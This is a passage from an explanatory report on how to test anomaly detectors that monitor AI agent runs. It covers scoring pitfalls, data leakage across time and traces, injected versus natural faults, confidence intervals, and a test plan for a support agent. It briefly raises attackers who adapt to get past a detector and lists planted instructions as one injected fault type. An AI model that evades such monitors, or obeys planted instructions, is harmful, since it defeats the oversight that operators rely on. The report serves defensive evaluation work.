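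Researchers have since proposed stricter rules. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes one rule that requires the detector to flag a minimum share of each anomalous stretch and another that requires an alert soon after the stretch begins. Lyu tested the replacement measures on six benchmarks and found that none gave a misleadingly good score to a single random attempt. When only the best of several random attempts was counted, affiliation-F1 became unreliable after three attempts and AUROC-type measures after about ten. Measures based on precision and recall mostly remained reliable. A paper should therefore state how many versions of a detector its developers tried.

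Ma and colleagues avoid point adjustment by scoring each action separately. The external tests in *Trajectory Guard* have a related fault, because they contain only failures and so can't measure false alarms. A monitor that scores steps can fairly get credit for catching a failed run if it flags any step, as long as flagging any step in a good run counts as a false alarm. Under that rule, a program that flagged 3% of steps at random would flag 78% of both good and bad 50-step runs, so its lack of skill would be obvious.

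### Training on the future

Computer logs, like agent traces, are sequences of recorded events. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) divided supercomputer logs into one-hour windows and selected the training windows either at random or in chronological order. Three neural detectors did much better with random selection, because their training data then included events from after the test windows. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) also found that splitting by time lowered most scores.

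One reason is that logs keep changing. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the first 70% of one supercomputer's log and tested them on the rest. Of the 2,746 message templates in the log, 1,222 first appeared in the test period. A study that builds its list of templates from the whole log gives the detector information from the test period, even if it hides the labels. For the support agent, the team should likewise compute the list of tools, the averages used for scaling and the principal components from the training period alone.

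### Why the steps of one trace belong together

Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of actions to the training set and 20% to the test set. If a trace has eight actions, a test action will almost always have another action from the same trace in the training set (the chance that it has none is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000). Neighbouring actions look alike because their features include all the earlier text, and they often have the same label too. A supervised detector can therefore do well by recognising the trace, which would also widen its lead over unsupervised detectors.

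Keeping each trace whole wouldn't fully solve the problem. Every room was run with all five backbones, with and without a conversion tool, so the same puzzle could still appear in both the training and test data. The safest split would put all runs of a room in the same set.

Different splits answer different questions about a live agent.

| What the team separates | What the test shows | What could leak otherwise |
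|---|---|---|
| Traces | Performance on a new run | Shared text and errors that carry over between steps |
| Tasks | Performance on a new kind of request | Which prompts tend to go wrong |
| Time periods | Performance next month | Future tools, products and message formats |
| Users | Performance on a new customer | One customer's habits and documents |
| Backbones | Performance after a change of model | One model's style and tool use |

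Separating tasks can lower a score sharply, as Zavrak found, and Pathak and colleagues don't report doing it.

A team doesn't have to combine every split in one test. If most of next month's customers already use the support agent, removing them would make the test unrealistically hard. A split by time gives the best estimate of everyday performance, and the team can report results for new customers and new kinds of request separately. Repeating the time split at several dates, as *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* does at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the log, shows whether the result depended on one unusual week.

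### Faults that security researchers keep finding

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) lists ten common faults and reports them even in papers at leading conferences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises the list, which includes base-rate neglect and data snooping, where a detector benefits from information it wouldn't have in practice. The table relates five of the other faults to studies of agents and language models.

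| Fault | A study open to it | A study less open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Pathak and colleagues, whose annotators disagreed on about 9% of writing traces | Ma and colleagues, whose software generates the correct answers |
| Spurious correlations | Mallen and colleagues, who used one name for normal prompts and another for anomalous ones | Johnston and colleagues, who tested with names that were new to the detector |
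| Biased choice of settings | Ma and colleagues, whose thresholds use the number of failures in the test set | *TrajGuard*, which chooses layers using a separate set of attacks |
| Testing only in the laboratory | *TrajAD*, which uses altered copies of public traces | Snowflake, which reviewed alerts from its employees' sessions |
| Unsuitable threat model | Solomon and colleagues, who used a fixed set of attacks | Ma and colleagues, who study mistakes that involve no attacker |

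The last fault is the hardest to remove. A high detection rate on fixed attacks doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could see which attempts raised alerts and adjust the next one. To test this, people who know how the detector works have to try to get past it.

### Choosing settings without labelled failures

The size of an autoencoder's bottleneck or a forest's subsample can change which runs the detector flags, but a team without labelled failures can't tell which setting is best. Han and colleagues note that few studies have addressed this problem. They used default settings throughout, as Ma and colleagues did for their tabular detectors. Using defaults may understate how well a tuned detector can perform, but it prevents the test labels from influencing the settings.

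A team can rule out some settings by fitting the detector separately to each half of its reference data and checking whether both versions pick out the same unusual runs. If they don't, the ranking depends too much on chance. Agreement doesn't show that the settings are good, because a detector that only measured run length would also be consistent. Averaging the rankings from several reasonable settings avoids relying on one of them.

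The team can also create a few artificial faults and keep the settings that detect them best. The final test then needs other kinds of fault, or it will measure only how well the team tuned the detector to those faults. The amount of training data is also a setting. *TrajAD*'s F1 was 85.3% with 50,000 samples and 81.8% with the full training set. The paper rightly gives the lower figure as its main result, since using the higher one would mean selecting the training set by its test score.

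### Injected faults, natural failures and recorded incidents

*TrajAD* produced 31,742 anomalies by changing one step in good traces from a public collection, for example by inserting a faulty thought, a wrong tool or a pointless loop. A language model then wrote the rest of each trace so that it followed from the change. Each anomaly is paired with its original trace. People who checked 500 samples agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

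The detector is a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on these labelled traces, so its results aren't direct evidence about the three unsupervised methods. They do illustrate the risks of artificial data. *TrajAD* reserved 10% of the samples from each task for testing but doesn't mention keeping each altered trace in the same set as its original. If the split was random, about nine in ten altered test traces had their good originals in the training set.

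In a second experiment, the researchers removed all tasks set in simulated physical environments from training and tested the detector only on those tasks. Its F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included them, so memorising the originals can't explain most of its success. But the same procedure produced the anomalies in every domain, so the detector may still have learned to recognise signs of editing.

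Wu and Keogh offer a way to make artificial faults more natural. They created an anomaly in recordings of a person with a limp by replacing one right-foot step with a real left-foot step. For the support agent, a team could replace the result of one order lookup with a real result for a different customer, then let the agent finish the run. If the agent didn't notice the swap, this would produce the wrong-order run with the usual three steps, and the team would know for certain that it was faulty.

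Natural failures, like those in the escape rooms, contain no signs of editing, but they are harder to label outside a puzzle with known answers. Wu and Keogh confirmed subtle anomalies in one signal by checking a second signal recorded at the same time, where an irregular heartbeat was obvious. A support team could similarly check suspected failures against refund records or complaints, as long as the detector doesn't use them as features.

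Recorded incidents are the most realistic evidence, but they are few and mostly limited to those somebody noticed. A detector could catch every known incident and still miss kinds that nobody has noticed. Injected faults can test for those kinds if a team can imagine them, so a good test uses both recorded incidents and injected faults and reports the results separately.

### What 18 out of 20 establishes

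Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 anomalies. The detection rate in the test is 90%, but another 20 anomalies could easily have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of anomalies, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With the same p and n = 200, it narrows to between 85% and 93%.

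The formula assumes the anomalies are independent. If all 20 came from four software bugs, the team has tested the detector on closer to four cases than 20. Catching four out of four gives an interval from 51% to 100%.

Small samples make comparisons even less certain. Suppose a second detector catches 16 of the same 20 anomalies, missing three that the first caught and catching one that the first missed. The difference between their scores depends only on those four cases, and two equally good detectors would split four disagreements at least that unevenly, in either direction, 62.5% of the time.

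### A test plan for the support agent

Suppose the support agent still completes 10,000 runs a day, the team has eight weeks of records, and its analysts can review 50 alerts a day.

1. Before looking at any results, the team writes down the features, the detectors and the limit of 50 alerts. It includes two simple rules for comparison, one that flags the longest runs and one that flags recorded errors.
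2. It fits the detectors and all scaling to weeks 1 to 4, and keeps week 5 for setting thresholds.
3. It uses tickets from week 6 to create loops and runs that stop too early, and chooses the detectors' settings with these.
4. It uses tickets from weeks 7 and 8 to create 50 faults of each of four kinds: loops, early stops, wrong orders and planted instructions. The last two play no part in choosing the settings. Each altered run stays in the same period as its original.
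5. It runs every detector once on weeks 7 and 8. Analysts review the alerts and a random sample of the other runs, without knowing which is which.
6. It replays 500 ordinary tickets on the model it expects to use next. The threshold should flag two or three of them. If it flags 40, the detector needs new reference data before the change.

The team reports each kind of fault separately. Suppose the best detector catches 45 of the 50 loops, which gives an interval of 79% to 96% for its detection rate, but the rule for long runs catches 46. The team could then use the rule instead of the detector to catch loops. If the detector also catches only one of the 50 wrong orders, its true detection rate for that fault is probably no higher than about 10%, and the team should add a direct check that the order number matches the ticket.
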